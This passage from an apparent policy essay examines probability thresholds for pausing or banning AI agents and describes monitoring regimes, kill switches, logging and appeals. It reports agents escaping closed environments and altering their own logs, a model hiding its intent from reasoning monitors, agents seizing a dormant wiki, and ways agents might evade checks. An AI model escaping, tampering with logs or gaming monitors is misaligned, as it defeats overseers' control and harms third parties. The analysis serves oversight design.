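The numbers in this example are invented. A developer runs 10,000 agent sessions, 10 of which would each do $100,000 of harm. A risk proxy, such as run length, flags 9 of those 10. It also flags 5% of the harmless sessions, or about 500. Only 9 of the roughly 509 flagged sessions are harmful, so p, the probability that a flagged session is harmful, is about 1.8%.

Suppose a restraint would prevent 90% of the harm, or $90,000 per harmful session. A pause that costs $500 is worthwhile if the probability of harm, p, is above 500/90,000, or 0.56%. The flagged sessions exceed that threshold, so the developer should pause them. Pausing all 509 would cost about $255,000 and prevent $810,000 of harm. A ban that costs $20,000 is worthwhile only if p is above 22%, so the flag does not justify it. Banning all 509 would cost about $10.2 million and prevent the same $810,000 of harm.

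Pausing all 10,000 sessions would be wasteful because it would prevent an average of only $90 of harm per session. Extra logging or an automatic check on every session could still be worthwhile if it prevented as much harm and cost less than $90 per session.

Published accuracy figures can mislead a developer who ignores the base rate. *StepShield* (2026) reports that a detector called LLMJudge caught 95.4% of rogue agent runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. About 60% of its alerts were correct in that test, where 8.1% of the runs were rogue. If only 0.1% were rogue, as in the invented example, fewer than 2% of its alerts would be correct. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 97% to 99% of flags were correct, largely because 87% of the test runs had failed. If 1% of runs failed and a detector wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, at most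 about 9% of its flags could be correct.

A detector can be useful even when most of its flags are wrong. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether monitors can predict unethical actions, calls a monitor informative only if at least 70% of its flags would be correct when 8% of cases are unethical. This threshold is reasonable for comparing monitors but poor for deciding when to pause an agent. In the invented example, a pause is worthwhile even though 98% of the flags are wrong.

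### What a breach adds

Now suppose that agents cross a stated boundary in half of harmful sessions, before the harm is done, and in 1% of harmless ones. Among the flagged sessions, they would cross it in an average of 4.5 of the 9 harmful ones and 5 of the 500 harmless ones. For a flagged session in which the agent crosses the boundary, p is therefore 4.5/9.5, or about 47%, and the ban passes.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, gives the same result. Before the breach, the odds of harm are 9 to 500. The breach is 50 times as common in harmful sessions as in harmless ones, so the likelihood ratio is 50. Multiplying the odds by 50 gives 450 to 500, a probability of 47%.

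| What the developer knows about the session | Chance of harm | $500 pause | $20,000 ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1% | Not justified | Not justified |
| The proxy flagged it | 1.8% | Justified | Not justified |
| It includes a breach, and nobody has checked the proxy | 4.8% | Justified | Not justified |
| The proxy flagged it and it includes a breach | 47% | Justified | Justified |

The breach is stronger evidence of a harmful session than the flag, which has a likelihood ratio of only 18. But the breach alone would not justify the ban, because harmful sessions are so rare that most breaches occur in harmless ones.

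The 47% assumes that the two signals are independent among harmless sessions and among harmful ones, meaning that a flagged session in either group is no more likely to include a breach than an unflagged one. If the proxy is run length, this could easily be false, since a long session gives an agent more chances to run into a boundary. In the extreme case, all 100 or so harmless sessions with a breach would be among the 500 flagged, p would be only about 4%, and the ban would fail. It would also fail if the breach rate among flagged harmless sessions were just over 3% instead of 1%. A developer can avoid the assumption by counting how many past sessions with both signals turned out to be harmful, although for rare harms there may be too few cases to count.

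Waiting for a breach also takes time, which can reduce e. If only 40% of the harm were still preventable when the breach came to light, the ban would need p above 50%, so 47% would not be enough.

Passing the test shows only that a ban is better than doing nothing. If the pause would prevent just as much harm, the ban would cost $19,500 more for no extra benefit. Suppose instead that after a breach the pause would prevent half of the harm and the ban 90%. The ban's extra protection would be worth about $18,900, slightly less than its extra cost, so the developer should still choose the pause. This comparison applies, in financial terms, the legal principle that a restraint should be the least restrictive one that will work.

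### What a clean record proves

An agent that has done no harm in 3,000 sessions may still be dangerous. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who reported no complications from keyhole operations.

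If a developer finds no harmful conduct in 3,000 sessions, the upper limit on the rate of harmful sessions is 0.1%, because at any higher rate the chance of finding none would be less than 5%. But a rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 harmful sessions in a million. To lower the limit to one in a million, the developer would need three million sessions with no harmful conduct.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that putting the upper limit into the formula as if it were an estimate of p can lead to bad decisions. A new agent with 30 clean sessions has an upper limit of about 10%. Treating that as the chance of harm would justify the $500 pause in every session, although nobody has seen the agent do anything wrong. The paper recommends using all the available information, such as the records of similar agents, instead of deliberately choosing a cautious number.

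Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean test result should lower the odds that a model has the higher of two possible harm rates. If the rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a clean result on 520 test prompts cuts those odds by a factor of about 14. If it is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the same result cuts them by a factor of only 1.3, and even 3,000 clean trials would cut them by a factor of about 4.5. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the lower rate is half that, 100,000 clean trials would not halve the odds.

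Tests that find no harm are therefore least informative about the rarest harms, which may include the worst. Kaur argues that better tests help more than larger ones. If a method draws out harmful behaviour from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, a single failure to draw it out cuts the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of nine. A method that succeeded equally often on both kinds of model could not distinguish them, even if its success rate were high.

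These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use, which is doubtful if a model can recognise a test. Published figures can also be too incomplete for a reader to do the calculations. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported rate of 0% may not mean zero cases if the developer does not state the number of trials or how it rounded. For example, four failures in 1,000 trials round to 0% when rounded to the nearest whole percent.

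A good record can create false confidence even when everyone knows it is short. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, note that the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it was destroyed in 1986, and that these successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. Nine launches are too few for the rule of three, but an exact calculation shows that those successes alone could not rule out a failure rate as high as 28% at 95% confidence.

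### Harm that nobody can undo

As the harm H grows, the threshold C / (e × H) falls towards zero. The $20,000 ban is justified only if p is above 22% when the harm is $100,000, above 0.22% when it is $10 million, and above about two in a million when it is $10 billion. In the invented example, even a session the proxy did not flag has about a one in 10,000 chance of harm. With a harm of $10 billion, the formula would therefore justify banning every session, flagged or not.

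There is a good case for risking a mistaken ban when the possible harm is mass death, because a regulator can lift the ban but cannot reverse the deaths. Kaplow thinks a regulator may be right to refuse a nuclear power plant a licence even when the probability of disaster is small.

Anyone who wants a restriction can justify it by describing a sufficiently terrible outcome. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton researchers quoted by Casper and colleagues, say it is not meaningful to estimate the risk from artificial general intelligence, because there are no past data to check the estimates against. A developer also could not easily prove such a fear wrong, since ruling out a risk of two in a million would take about 1.5 million sessions without harmful conduct. Louisiana similarly required Terry Foucha to prove he was not dangerous before it would release him from a psychiatric hospital.

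A large H also does not determine the other terms. If a competitor would release an equally dangerous model the next week, e may be close to zero. C can be large too, since withholding a model that finds software flaws might leave a hospital or a power grid open to attack. A regulator who counts the remote disasters a restriction might prevent also has to count the ones it might cause.

A standard of proof can require confidence in the estimated probability of harm as well as identifying a feared outcome. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) discusses legal scholar Fredrick Vars's proposal that courts detain a person only if they are at least 90% confident that the person's chance of reoffending is above 50%. With one real assessment tool, this would mean detaining only people with a predicted risk of 65% or more. Slobogin has called such two-level standards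 a possible "sleight of hand" because they can make a low standard sound high. They also favour inaction when evidence is scarce, as it usually is for unprecedented harms. Jellema notes the objection that uncertainty about an estimate is as much a reason to raise it as to lower it.

Marín and Chaudhary would count uncertainty against the agent, letting it act only if the evidence that it can act correctly outweighs an upper estimate of the unobservable risks plus a safety margin. Their rule doesn't require proof of a rare danger, but it also doesn't account for what is lost by refusing, so it could block a very useful action as readily as a trivial one.

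A more workable requirement is evidence for each part of the calculation. A regulator could accept a very low p where the harm would be irreversible, but would still have to describe a specific route to the harm, show that the system has the abilities it requires and explain how the restraint would block it. A general fear that a capable model might do something terrible would not be enough. For attacks on company networks, AISI's Zero Energy results would largely meet the requirement about ability.

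### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which AI abilities improve quickly but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report does not recommend a particular policy.

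Some researchers want strong evidence before governments adopt measures that are hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues object that the available evidence is biased towards harms that are easy to measure or have happened before. Companies also choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and the company never published a report explaining why. If companies can withhold such evidence, governments may not get it by waiting.

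Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's efforts to delay regulation, and note that five of the seventeen people who wrote one prominent call had industry ties that it did not disclose. Those ties are a reason to check the call carefully, but they do not show that it is wrong.

Casper and colleagues' strongest argument rests on the difference between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which limit how they do it. Process rules might require developers to register models, assess risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to delay a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, which usually cost much less and produce the missing evidence. They likewise defend compute thresholds as a trigger for registration, because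 a mistake would mean only some unnecessary paperwork.

If a ban were the only restraint that worked in the invented example, a developer with only the proxy would ban nothing and prevent no harm. If it could also detect breaches from logs in time, it would ban about 9.5 of the flagged sessions at a cost of $190,000 and prevent $405,000 of harm. The logs would be worth up to $215,000, even though they prevent no harm by themselves. The case for collecting such information is weaker if it is expensive or if nobody would act on it.

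### Comparison with legal standards of proof

The thresholds in the example are much lower than those courts use. Even the 47% that justified the ban is just short of the ordinary civil standard. According to Kaplow, this is because conventional standards of proof set a probability without considering the consequences in the particular case. Kaplow presumes that agencies licensing drugs or power stations do weigh those consequences.

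The 47% is the chance that the session will do harm, but a court would usually ask first whether the agent crossed the boundary, which a reliable log could prove almost conclusively. A rule for agents could require clear proof of the breach and accept a lower probability for the harm that may follow.

People may reject a threshold that follows correctly from their own assumptions. Jellema considers an imaginary law that would detain repeat violent offenders for up to two years. He first assumes that failing to detain a dangerous person is ten times as bad as detaining a harmless one, and calculates a threshold of about 10%, which he finds "far too low". He then decides that wrongful detention is nearly as bad as a missed crime, and arrives at about 50%. Adjusting the inputs until the answer seems right forces a person to say which assumption they have changed and why, though it can look like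 cheating.

### Costs that are hard to price

People disagree sharply about how bad each kind of mistake is. Jellema describes a survey on physical restraints in psychiatric hospitals. The typical former patient thought one unnecessary restraint was as bad as 141 failures to restrain someone who needed it, while the typical doctor thought one such failure was as bad as seven unnecessary restraints. Based on those ratios alone, the threshold for restraint would be above 99% for the patients and 12.5% for the doctors. A developer that sets C for its own customers, or H for strangers whom its agents might harm, could choose values just as far from the ones those people would give.

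Unfairness is part of the harm of a needless restriction. Jellema lists being unjustly treated as dangerous as a separate harm of wrongful detention, but leaves open whether such an injustice belongs in a calculation. A paused agent probably suffers no such injustice, but a user whose account the developer restricts may. The unfairness is greater if the same people are stopped repeatedly, as security workers can be when a filter reacts to their ordinary vocabulary. The formula gives the same result for $250,000 in losses from needless pauses whether 500 customers lose $500 each or one customer loses the full amount.

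False alarms can also make a system less effective. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which describes a detector for unauthorised agents on company computers, says that a mistaken alert takes a security analyst a few minutes to handle. But if users have to respond to the alerts themselves, a detector that interrupts them too often will lose their trust within a day. Users who learn to dismiss alerts as false alarms accumulate will dismiss the correct ones too.

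Restraints also affect people who are not restrained. A company might stop using agents for legitimate security tests because it fears losing its account. Kaplow calls this chilling, and argues that when a penalty is meant to influence future behaviour, the regulator should set the evidence threshold by comparing the harmful activity the penalty deters with the useful activity it discourages, rather than by the base rate.

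Compensation can reduce some of the unfairness. In the invented example, pausing the flagged sessions saves about $555,000 more than it costs. The developer could repay the owners of the 500 harmless sessions in full for $250,000, and the pauses would still be worthwhile, because the cost of the pauses already includes that $250,000. But if the pauses protect strangers, the developer itself saves nothing and may have little reason to pay unless the law makes it liable for the harm.

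## How a monitoring regime turns signals into restraints

A probability threshold is useful only if someone notices the signal in time and can act on it. A monitoring regime consists of the rules, software and staff that make this possible. It starts with a written boundary, and with an identifier and a log for each agent. When the software detects a possible breach, staff triage the alert by quickly checking whether it is serious. An interim pause may follow, then a review, a restraint that fits the findings, and restoration.

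An invented case shows how the stages connect. An insurance company uses an agent to prepare quarterly reports. The agent has permission to send email and to read the claims database, which contains medical details. One afternoon it reads 400 claims and then drafts an email to an address outside the company.

### A boundary that covers sequences

The insurer has to decide in advance what the agent may not do, so that its staff have fair warning and investigators have a definite breach to look for. The insurer wants to stop medical details from reaching outsiders, which would require the agent to read a claim and then send an email. A list of forbidden actions would not help, because the agent's job requires both actions.

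Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, use a similar example, a database read followed by an external email, to argue that rules should apply to an agent's whole path. A path is the sequence of steps the agent takes on a task, with the input and output of each step. A policy is a function that scores the next step in the light of the earlier ones:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

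A is the agent, P is its path so far, s* is its proposed next step, and Σ is a shared record of what all the organisation's agents have done. The result is the probability that s* would violate the policy.

Ordinary access control is a special case that ignores P and Σ. It returns 0 if the agent has permission for that type of action and 1 if it does not, so it cannot treat the same email differently depending on what the agent read beforehand. An instruction in the agent's prompt does not count as a policy because it makes a violation less likely but cannot stop one.

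One of the sample policies fits the insurer's problem. Each data source has a sensitivity level, and the system records the highest level the agent has read. If the agent's next step would send anything outside the organisation, the score is that level divided by the scale's maximum. On a ten-point scale, an agent that had read medical claims rated 8 would score 0.8 for the email, while one that had read only a public price list rated 1 would score 0.1. But the policy doesn't take the email's content into account, so the first agent would also score 0.8 for sending a harmless question about a meeting time.

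The shared record Σ covers violations that involve more than one agent. For example, a financial firm may have to keep its advisers' knowledge of a pending deal away from its traders. If an advisory agent reads about the deal and then delegates work to a trading agent, together they can breach that barrier even though each stayed within its own permissions.

An organisation with several policies combines their scores:

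v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

The value v is the chance that the step violates at least one policy. If ten policies each give a score of 0.05, v is about 0.40, so the system may block a step that no single policy would have blocked. The formula assumes the policies are independent, so it double-counts a fact that raises the scores of two policies. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running new policies for a while in a mode that records scores without acting on them.

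The organisation aims to get as much useful work as possible while keeping the expected number of violations within a budget. If it aimed only to stay within the budget, it could do so by blocking everything. Kaptein and colleagues count only the score of a task's final step towards the budget. If the insurer let the email through and the agent then saved a harmless file, the final step would score 0 under the sample policy and the leak would not count. Using the highest score reached during the task would fix this.

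The case for judging sequences rests on logic, but only experiments can show whether such a system can work with a tolerable number of errors, and the paper reports none. Its three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, whose product they describe as an example. The product treats scores as severity ratings because nobody yet has enough labelled records to turn scores into reliable probabilities.

A written boundary can also fail because another text contradicts it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a research model that was instructed to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit results on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it and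 later used its method in record-setting entries, so no restraint could undo the disclosure.

### Knowing which agent acted

Restraining an agent requires evidence about that particular agent, so the insurer needs to know which agent drafted the email and what it had read. Kaptein and colleagues would register each agent's purpose, owner and risk level, and a digital fingerprint of its instructions and tools. The system checks the fingerprint at the start of each task and refuses to run an agent that has changed since registration.

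Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can show that an agent had permission to enter a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. They propose an Autonomy Under Law Architecture, in which a registry would tie every agent to an identified person or company. Software would check each act, as it happens, against machine-readable legal instruments that take account of the law then in force. The design also includes a "legal kill switch" to revoke an agent's authority. They list empirical validation among the open questions.

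US banks have begun to apply simpler versions of these ideas. Hindustan Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that several large and mid-sized banks set up teams after the Hugging Face intrusion to look for similar weaknesses in their own systems. Banks need to record which systems an agent entered, what it did there and whether a person approved it. They are also keeping these records and their passwords where agents cannot reach them, which is sensible because some of the agents in the Hugging Face case tried to alter their own logs.

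OpenAI has proposed a similar protection for its training runs. Its September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, recommend storing transcripts in a tamper-proof form. One option is write-once storage, which nobody can edit afterwards, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

Even an accurate log can be misleading. If an agent writes a program and runs it, the log may show a single step even though the program read a thousand files. An agent that uses an employee's login appears in the records as that employee, and banks are studying how to detect this.

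### Detection and triage

OpenAI's rules of August 2026 are the most detailed public example of the next stages. The company's monitoring system begins with classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token. These pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power. The investigators examine the agent's tool use, any written reasoning and the full sequence of its activity. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

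This arrangement saves money because only suspicious activity is examined with the expensive method. It still adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, though OpenAI says the amount varies a lot between jobs. A company spokesperson said customers would not pay for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

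OpenAI's rules use both predicted risk and demonstrated conduct as grounds for restraint. OpenAI uses a proxy for risk to decide which work to monitor. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it monitors all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools. It then decides whether to pause an agent based on what the agent does. This follows the principle of using the least restrictive measure, because monitoring lets harmless work continue.

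Detection fails if the evidence it relies on is incomplete. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real goals. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's research found that monitoring this reasoning "can cause a model to hide its intent". A model that loses reward for writing down a plan to cheat may learn to leave out the plan and cheat anyway. The September guidelines therefore advise developers to hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that set its rewards.

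OpenAI tested the new system by replaying recorded activity from the Hugging Face case. The alert came about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their closed environment, long before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The test favoured the system because the company already knew what had gone wrong. The September breach, in which a training agent reached the live internet, is better evidence. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but one real case is not enough to estimate how many others the system would miss.

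### The 30-minute rule

The August rules contain two separate 30-minute periods. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects concerning activity. If the activity appears to breach a critical security boundary, the alert gets the highest priority and pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity.

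An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after the system first detected a problem, even if everyone met the targets. That hour does not include the time before detection. An hour's delay would have been acceptable in the Hugging Face intrusion, which took days, but the insurer could lose its customers' medical details in the second it takes to send an email.

In the second period, the burden of proof is on those who want to continue the run. Suppose after half an hour the staff think there is a 70% chance that the alert is false. The run could continue under the ordinary civil standard, since nobody would have proved a breach, but OpenAI's rule requires it to stop because the staff have not ruled one out.

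This reverses the usual legal rule that the authorities must justify a restraint. The threshold formula supports the reversal for a pause that is short and does little harm. The developer also has the logs and can best explain what its agent was doing.

But a restraint that is so easy to impose needs a strict time limit, as in *McNeil*. OpenAI's rule sets a deadline for starting a pause but none for ending it. If nobody had time to finish the review, an agent could remain paused for weeks on evidence that justified only an hour.

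Staff can also undermine the rule by clearing alerts too easily. They face a deadline, and their colleagues may be waiting for the run to finish. When a security tool flagged one of the hacking evaluations in June, the on-call staff let the evaluation continue. The August rule would have required them to show that the alert was false, but the outcome would still have depended on their judgement.

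OpenAI has since moved towards automatic pauses. Its September guidelines propose a priority alert that pages someone and pauses the run at the same time. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that by November, work in OpenAI's training environments stopped automatically if monitoring detected that a model had reached the internet. An automatic stop works well here because no model in training is supposed to have live internet access, so nobody needs to judge whether the contact was justified. It would work less well for the insurer, since many emails to outsiders are legitimate.

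### Stopping an action before it happens

Kaptein and colleagues distinguish monitoring systems that check a step before the agent takes it from those that read the logs afterwards. Only the first type can prevent a violation. A company that rents an agent from an outside provider may have access only to logs, which it can use to investigate a violation but not to block one.

A system that checks each step in advance can allow it, block it and end the task, or "steer" the agent, for example by reminding it of the rule or holding the step until a person approves it. The insurer would probably hold the email and show a manager what the agent had read. This is milder than stopping the agent, because the agent could carry on with the rest of the report once the manager had decided.

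Human approval also has limits. A large group of agents can produce more requests than anyone can read properly, and a manager with a long transcript and little time may just click "approve". An attacker can also lead an agent to the point of approval through a series of innocent-looking steps. Kaptein and colleagues conclude that a policy should select the few steps that need human approval and show the approver the relevant parts of the agent's path.

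An agent that can write and run code might avoid the check by contacting another system directly. The usual answer is to confine the agent to a closed environment and keep the controls outside it. Blycha and colleagues mention a platform from the chipmaker Nvidia that can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave its environment.

### Control Room

A decision to pause has no effect unless someone can carry it out. Control Room, which OpenAI introduced in November 2026, pauses research jobs by cutting off the supply of model output. OpenAI did not want to rely on each program to stop itself, because its research jobs run on many different programs that change often.

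A research job needs an approved safety case before it can use a model as an agent. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. The job then sends its identification number with every request for model output, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. Raj explains that after a stop order, Control Room marks the job as terminated and rejects its later requests. This can take up to 35 seconds because the system briefly stores recent permissions to avoid checking each of a huge number of requests afresh. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

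An approved safety case is a weaker guarantee than it may sound. OpenAI itself treats safety cases as a goal it is working towards and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

If Control Room breaks down, it denies every request, which engineers call failing closed. If it failed open instead, agents would run without supervision, and an attacker could remove the restraint by disabling Control Room. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, OpenAI applied the rule first to research on its most advanced models and planned to extend it to the rest within days. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside Control Room.

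Kaptein and colleagues consider failing closed the only acceptable default where a regulator requires guarantees. The consequences of stopping an agent depend on what it does. A research laboratory loses some time, but a bank whose fraud-detection agent stops may let fraudulent payments through. Hindustan Times reported that banks are testing backup processes for fraud detection, loan processing and financial-crime reviews, so that they can shut an agent down without serious disruption.

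Stopping the model does not necessarily stop everything it has started. The research program behind a terminated job may continue without further model output, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. For example, a file-copying program that an agent had already started might keep running. Banks are reviewing kill switches that would disconnect an agent from other systems and identify any processes it had created.

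The 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the order, so they exclude detection and triage, which can take far longer. OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room to stop a job or how many of those stops followed false alerts. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the company stops too many jobs or too few.

### Review, new tests and restored access

In July 2026, OpenAI published an account of how it paused and later restored access to a model built to work on its own for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture of Paul Erdős. During limited internal use, staff saw it take actions its instructions did not allow. OpenAI paused access because its earlier tests had not revealed this behaviour.

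The company then turned the incidents into new tests and used those tests to improve the model. The incidents happened partly because its models became worse at remembering instructions as a task went on. Training the model to remember them kept its behaviour within bounds for longer.

OpenAI also added trajectory monitoring, which reads the whole session as it develops and can pause it if the model appears to be getting round a limit. The user receives an alert, examines what happened and can let the work continue if the alert was false. This keeps the pause short, but the person making the decision is also the one who wants the work done. The August rules provide a more independent check because they page separate safety and security teams.

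Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company rated all the missed ones low severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on its machine. The command failed only because it timed out, so the low rating may partly reflect luck.

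Replaying known incidents is a natural way to test whether to restore a model's access, but the model may behave differently on a second attempt, as OpenAI acknowledges. An uneventful replay therefore does not prove that the safeguards worked. Success on known incidents is also weak evidence of success on new ones. OpenAI restored only limited access and kept monitoring the model, which is a reasonable response to both problems. It reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

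OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it traced the Hugging Face breach to its own agents. It later said its monitoring had not covered every run that used tools. The improved safeguards may have worked well for the model's internal users, but they did not cover all of the company's agents.

The insurer's review could follow the same course. Suppose the insurer finds that one of the 400 claims contained an outsider's hidden instructions and that the agent obeyed them. The fault is letting an agent both read untrusted documents and send email freely. The insurer could require approval for outside emails from any agent that has read claims, then replay the same claim to check that the email no longer goes out. It would have no reason to withdraw the agent or to restrict agents that never read claims.

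### Graduated sanctions

A single breach rarely calls for the most severe restraint, but repeated breaches may. Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, sets out escalating sanctions for AI agents that maintain a shared store of knowledge. An agent that breaks the rules first gets a warning. Further violations lead to a limit on how fast it can contribute, then suspension of some privileges, and eventually a ban. Poor content counts for little, while coordinated manipulation and abuse of the system count heavily.

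The idea comes from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries. People usually remember a warning, but many agents keep no memory between sessions, so a warning may not change what they do next. Johnson therefore has the system enforce each sanction as a limit on access. The early limits may still influence an attentive operator, who can see that stricter ones will follow. If the operator does nothing, the limits at least reduce how much harm the agent can do.

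Johnson would treat faulty agents differently. An agent that makes random errors, such as submitting the same entry twice, probably has a software bug. Johnson would quarantine it, so that its votes count for less and its contributions wait in a low-priority queue. Quarantine does not move the agent up the ladder, but if nobody repairs the agent within a time limit, the ordinary sanctions apply. This follows two of the legal principles, because it keeps a preventive measure separate from punishment and does not let that measure continue indefinitely.

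The test for telling a fault from an attack is less convincing. Johnson treats random errors as a sign of malfunction and systematic bias related to content quality as a sign of hostile intent. But a bug can also cause systematic errors, such as by making an agent reject every well-sourced article over a certain length. An attacker could also add random mistakes to appear to be malfunctioning.

Johnson simulated the wider system with 100 agents of seven types. When many agents behaved badly, about 81% of the entries the system accepted were good, compared with 74% under simple majority voting. The simulation did not use the sanctions, so this result is not evidence that they work.

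US banks are restricting their AI agents without waiting for misconduct. They are limiting how long an agent can work, how much it can do, which credentials it has and which systems it can enter. Hindustan Times reported that no bank had so far had an incident like the one at Hugging Face, so these limits are proxy rules. As with other proxies, the limits on access are easier to defend than the limit on working time. A bank can combine proxy rules with graduated sanctions by starting every agent with modest permissions and reserving the sanctions for agents that exceed them.

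### Notice, appeal and independent review

An operator cannot contest a restraint without knowing that it exists and why it was imposed. Johnson's system lets agents and operators look up their current sanctions and the rules at any time, and ignorance of either is not a defence. The system also notifies the operator directly at the higher levels of the ladder. A small business that did not think to check might miss the early warnings, so notifying operators from the first step would be fairer.

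Kaptein and colleagues warn that an agent with a long memory and access to its own scores could learn to stay just below the threshold. A developer can reduce this risk of full disclosure by giving its reasons to the operator and keeping the scores from the agent.

Appeals work best when someone else can repeat the original decision. Kaptein and colleagues require each policy to give the same score for the same inputs. If the log also records which version of each policy was in force, an auditor can recalculate the score and check whether the system applied its rules correctly. An AI investigator may reach different conclusions each time it reads the same transcript. Whoever hears an appeal against its finding should therefore go back to the transcript and not just run the investigator again.

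The timing of an appeal matters as much as its quality. Anthropic's safeguards blocked the engineer's security work, and an exemption would have taken several working days. A customer whose agent is on hold needs an answer within hours, from someone who did not impose the pause. Johnson's rules for disputed content exclude the original reviewers from the second panel, and the same rule would suit disputes about sanctions.

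Reviewers inside a developer are less likely to be independent. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own leaders make up its Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee oversees what senior management does with the group's advice. In November, OpenAI said that it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to public release. The advisory group "may" take part in these decisions, so its involvement is not automatic. Internal reviewers understand the systems well, but their employer loses money during a pause.

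OpenAI brought in outsiders after the Hugging Face intrusion. The Next Web reported that the security company CrowdStrike helped review the incident, while METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, assessed the models' behaviour. This gave OpenAI expert criticism of one incident, but a standing reviewer with access to the logs could also check decisions that never become public, including decisions to let a suspicious run continue.

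People outside the company also need to be told if an agent has affected them. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a process for any employee to report suspected misbehaviour to the safety and alignment teams. The company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within 12, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. Complex cases can take longer, particularly if they involve third parties. The delay is understandable, but it means that the third parties, who have the most at stake, may wait the longest.

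The process responds to OpenAI's failure to acknowledge some earlier incidents until others reported them, as CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* describes. In one case, OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki site. Company officials knew but did not disclose it because they did not regard it as a security incident. A website's owner might well disagree, which is a reason not to let the developer alone decide what counts as one.

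### The privacy cost of logging

Every stage of the regime depends on records, which can also cause harm. The insurer's log would contain the 400 medical claims the agent had read. A thief who could not get into the claims database might find the same information in the log, which may be less well protected. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail contains the data it is supposed to protect.

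Under most of the sample policies, judging an agent's whole path requires only a short summary, such as the highest sensitivity level the agent has reached, the number of steps it has taken and whether a person has given approval. The full content matters later, when an investigator wants to know why the agent acted or an operator appeals. Kaptein and colleagues therefore suggest two levels of storage. Auditors would have broad access to the summaries, and only people investigating an incident could open the full content.

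Protection against tampering can conflict with privacy. Write-once storage prevents an agent from deleting evidence, but it also prevents the insurer from deleting a customer's medical details on request. A fixed expiry date is a possible compromise. If the insurer kept the content for 90 days, an operator could appeal with the full evidence during that time, and only the summary would remain afterward.

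OpenAI now monitors its most advanced models across most internal and external uses, and nearly all of that activity is presumably harmless. Monitoring is a mild restraint on an agent, but it may not seem mild to the people whose messages and files are monitored too. A developer that counts only the computing power monitoring uses will therefore underestimate its burden.

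## What AI laws and regulators act on

Government powers over AI differ mainly in what triggers them. Laws usually use proxies such as training compute and company revenue to determine which developers have extra duties, while a serious incident triggers a duty to report. Few laws let an official stop a system, and those that do usually require a finding about that specific system's risk or conduct.

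### The EU AI Act

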